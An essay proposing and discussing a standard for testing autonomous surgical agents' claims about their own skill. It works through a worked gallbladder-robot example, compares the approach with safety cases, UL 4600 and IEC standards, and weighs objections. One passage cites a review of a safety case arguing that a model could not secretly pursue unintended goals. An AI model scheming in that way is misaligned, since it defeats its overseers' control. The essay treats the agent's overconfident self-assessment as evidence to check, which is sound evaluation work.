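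On the bench, the robot fails in 15 of the 60 operations. In seven of the 15, a clip slips and a supervisor has to take over, and the simulated robot fails in the same seven. In another five, the clip closes on only part of the duct, and the duct leaks when the examiners pump fluid through it. In the last three, the robot tears the liver badly enough to need repair. The simulator records these last eight operations as successes because it doesn't model leaks or tears.

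The bench trials refute the claim. They produced eight serious errors in 60 operations, or 13%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 25%. If the true rate were 1%, a result this bad would occur about once in six million such tests. Pig livers on a bench may tear more easily than living human ones, but counting only the five leaking clips, a result this bad would still occur about once in 3,000 tests.

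The agent's own answers were somewhat useful. It had given its lowest estimate, 82%, for cases in which a clip slips, and these accounted for nearly half of the failures. But it didn't warn of the leaks or the torn livers.

The evaluator refuses the request for the robot to work alone. Supervised operations on patients also have to wait, because a surgeon who approves each clip might not spot a small leak, and the robot can tear the liver between approvals. The developers go back to bench work on three weaknesses. The robot has to recover a slipped clip or stop, check that the whole duct is inside the clip before closing it, and pull on the liver within a force limit that the policy can't override. The developers should also add leaks and tears to the simulator. The new version then restarts the examination with new cases and new organs.

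### What would earn more freedom

| Permission | Result that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Operating on patients, with a surgeon approving every clip and cut | 299 bench operations on different organs without a serious error, and 14 staged errors that the supervising surgeon stops in time |
| Operating with a surgeon watching but not approving each action | 299 patients, with approval of every clip and cut, without a serious error or one that the surgeon had to prevent |
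| Operating with a surgeon on call | Another 299 patients, with a surgeon watching, without a serious error and with at most one takeover, plus a safe stop in all of 59 staged emergencies on the bench |

The 299 bench operations would support the 1% limit on the bench. Stopping all 14 staged errors would support the conclusion that the surgeon catches at least 80% of them. If both figures hold for patients, the share of operations in which a serious error gets past the surgeon is at most:

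1% × (1 − 0.80) = 0.2%

Surgeons injure a bile duct in about 0.4% of planned operations, so patients in the trial would probably face no more risk than usual. With only 59 clean bench operations, the ceiling on their risk would be 1%, which is hard to justify to a patient who could have an ordinary operation instead. The calculation is still optimistic, because a surgeon who expects staged errors will watch more closely than usual. Bench operations also can't show whether clips hold in a breathing body, so a small animal trial might be justified first.

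For the last step, one takeover in 299 operations supports a takeover rate of at most about 1.6%, and 59 safe stops support a failure-to-stop rate of at most 5%. The agent would then need help and fail to stop in no more than about 0.08% of operations. The hospital would also have to show that a surgeon can reach the table before a stopped operation becomes dangerous.

At ten operations a week, the two series on patients would take about 14 months. After that, the hospital would keep a running chart of failures for as long as it used the agent.

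### Comparison with existing safety standards

Existing safety standards mostly set out what developers have to show about a machine. One widely used method is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Developers are supposed to start a safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system.

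Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI rely mostly on tests of a finished system. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, as well as tests. The nine clauses also rely too heavily on testing the finished system. A force limit built in at the start might prevent more torn livers than any examination could detect, so the clauses would work better as part of a safety case than as a replacement for one.

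*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends limiting a nuclear robot's safety claims to the system's autonomous parts and specifying how the system handles failures without human help. The same advice would suit the gallbladder agent.

A safety case could in principle include an agent's statement about itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into categories that include tests, comparisons, expert judgement, data from real use and explanations of how a model works. An agent's statement about its own skill doesn't fit any of these well unless the evaluator treats the agent as an expert.

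*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes something close to that, called deference. Evaluators could accept an AI adviser's judgement that other AI systems are safe, provided the adviser has shown that it is competent, well calibrated and trustworthy. One version relies on several advisers agreeing, and assumes they are unlikely to share the same mistake. In the programming tests, however, three models mostly shared the same wrong predictions. The gallbladder agent also wouldn't qualify as an adviser, because it is vouching for itself and has no record of calibration in surgery.

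UL 4600 applies the safety case method to self-driving vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The developer has to write a safety case and then use safety performance indicators to check that it stays valid (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). Fratrik and Nneji (2020) explain in their slides that the indicators test the assumptions in the safety case as well as the vehicle's behaviour. For the gallbladder agent, one indicator could be the share of patients with inflamed gallbladders, because the claim assumes little inflammation.

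This standard leaves the developer a lot of freedom. Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes it, states that it sets no pass marks or acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that whoever creates the safety case is responsible for defining what "safe" means. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, an independent assessor must examine the safety case but can work for the same company as the developer, and the developer doesn't have to publish the case. Clauses 4, 5 and 9 are stricter on all these points.

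UL 4600 also wouldn't cover the stages in which a surgeon supervises the agent. The scope in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) excludes a human driver's vigilance and ability to take control. It includes the vehicle's part in handing over control but doesn't mention a vehicle's statements about its own competence.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets minimum safety requirements for surgical robots in Part 2-77 of its *Medical electrical equipment* (2019). Regulators objected to the word "robot" because it implied that the machine was performing the operation. The committee settled on "robotically assisted surgical equipment" and agreed that it only assists a surgeon, who keeps some control or supervision. The manufacturer must ensure that any degradation in the robot's motion control or in information essential to the surgery does not create an unacceptable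 risk. The clauses cover usability and hazards such as electricity, heat and moving parts, but none is devoted to the equipment's statements about its own skill. That is understandable, since there is little reason for equipment that only assists to claim that it can perform surgery. A draft second edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), was open for public comment until 28 August.

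Part 4-1 of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) deals directly with autonomy, but it gives manufacturers guidance rather than requirements. It notes that existing standards did not fully address higher levels of autonomy and that the field was changing too fast for a general standard. It has sections on whether the operator understands the situation, can react in time and can detect the machine's errors, all of which matter when a surgeon supervises an agent. It has no section on how far the operator should believe the machine's reports about its own ability.

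### Objections to the standard

Examinations on this scale take a lot of work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six people spent about four person-months reviewing a single published safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers found that the case did not define severe harm or make clear whether it covered only the language model or also the tools and safeguards around it. A claim that satisfied clause 1 would have settled both points before the review began.

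Hospitals can share much of the cost, because one examination of a version of an agent provides evidence for every hospital that wants to use that version. Bad agents are also relatively cheap to reject. The gallbladder agent failed after 60 bench operations, before the examiners had recruited any patients. Small developers might still be unable to afford a full examination, which could leave the market to a few large companies.

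Delay is more serious where patients can't get surgery at all. Researchers described the San Diego pig operations as a possible "gamechanger" for hospitals, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Surgie' the humanoid robot makes history with world-first live animal surgeries* (2026). But the gallbladder agent wouldn't give those patients access to surgery even if it never made a mistake, because its claim applies only after a surgeon has exposed both tubes.

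The objection would be much stronger for an agent that could do the whole operation. Clause 5 allows for this by letting the evaluator accept a higher error limit, and so require fewer trials, if patients would otherwise go untreated. But an injury is also more dangerous where no surgeon can repair it. A remote surgeon might prevent some injuries by approving each clip over a video link, but the robot would have to stop safely if the connection failed.

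Examiners may also depend on the developer, however carefully the evaluator chooses them. Only the developer can supply the exact software, and probably only its engineers know how to set up the robot. The reviewers of the DeepMind safety case had little contact with the company, which helped their independence, but they also had no access to the hazard analyses behind the case, if any existed.

One solution is for the hospital's malpractice insurer to choose the examiners, with the developer paying a fixed fee in advance. The insurer loses money if a dangerous robot passes. The insurer might be too quick to reject a new robot, but publishing the results would make an unreasonable refusal easier to challenge.

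Holding an agent to a higher standard than a surgeon can also injure patients, if the agent would have operated better. Suppose a robot makes serious errors in 0.1% of operations and surgeons make them in 0.4%. If a hospital's surgeons do about 300 operations during a seven-month delay that the robot could have done, the delay leads to about one extra injury. If the robot is instead as bad as the one on the bench, approving it without the delay would cause about 40 serious errors.

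With these figures, waiting does less harm on average unless the evaluator is already about 98% sure that the robot is the good one. If the bad robot's error rate were only 2%, the evaluator would still need to be about 84% sure. After hearing the agent's claim, the evaluator is still far less sure than either case requires.

The examination would reject many good robots. A robot with a true serious-error rate of 0.1% has only a 41% chance of completing all three series of 299 operations without a serious error. If each series instead allowed up to two serious errors in 628 operations, the robot's chance of passing all three would be about 92%, but the examination would require more than twice as many operations. Hospitals that can run the longer series should use it.

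People can also follow fixed rules instead of thinking about the particular robot. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into hard standards, because the strength of a safety case is that developers can adapt the argument to the system. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer wanted to do. The clauses therefore fix the method and leave the error limit to the evaluator, who has to justify it for each task. An evaluator could still copy the 1% limit from this example without asking whether it suits the next robot.

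Developers may worry that publishing failures will frighten patients and help competitors, and some might be tempted to call failures something else. The examiners should therefore keep the record during the examination, and the hospital should keep it afterwards. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the risks of AI systems with bodies, also calls for standardised incident reporting and post-incident analysis. A public record could eventually shorten examinations. If dozens of similar agents had known error rates, a new one would not have to prove everything through its own trials.

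### A lighter version for low-harm tasks

Nine clauses would be excessive for a robot that carries clean towels to a ward. A lighter version suits tasks where errors do little harm, are easy to undo, and are soon noticed. The last condition is easy to overlook, but even dropped gauze can become dangerous if nobody sees it fall, because the surgeon may close the wound with the gauze still inside.

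For the towel robot, the developer writes a few sentences stating the task, the place and what counts as a failure. Good simulator results are enough to start real trials, without any paired trials. Hospital staff then watch 20 deliveries. If all 20 succeed, that rules out failure rates above about 14%, which is good enough when the worst likely outcome is a late towel.

Ordinary use replaces the remaining stages. The staff log failures, send the log to the developer and pause the robot if it fails three times in any ten deliveries. After an update, they watch a few more deliveries before letting the robot work unsupervised again.

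The staff can give the agent's confidence some weight here, because checking it takes little effort. Once they have compared about 100 of its forecasts with what happened, they can correct the forecasts for overconfidence and use them to decide which deliveries to check.

The permission still covers only towels. If the hospital wants the same robot to deliver medicines, the full standard applies, because a mistake could seriously harm a patient before anyone notices.
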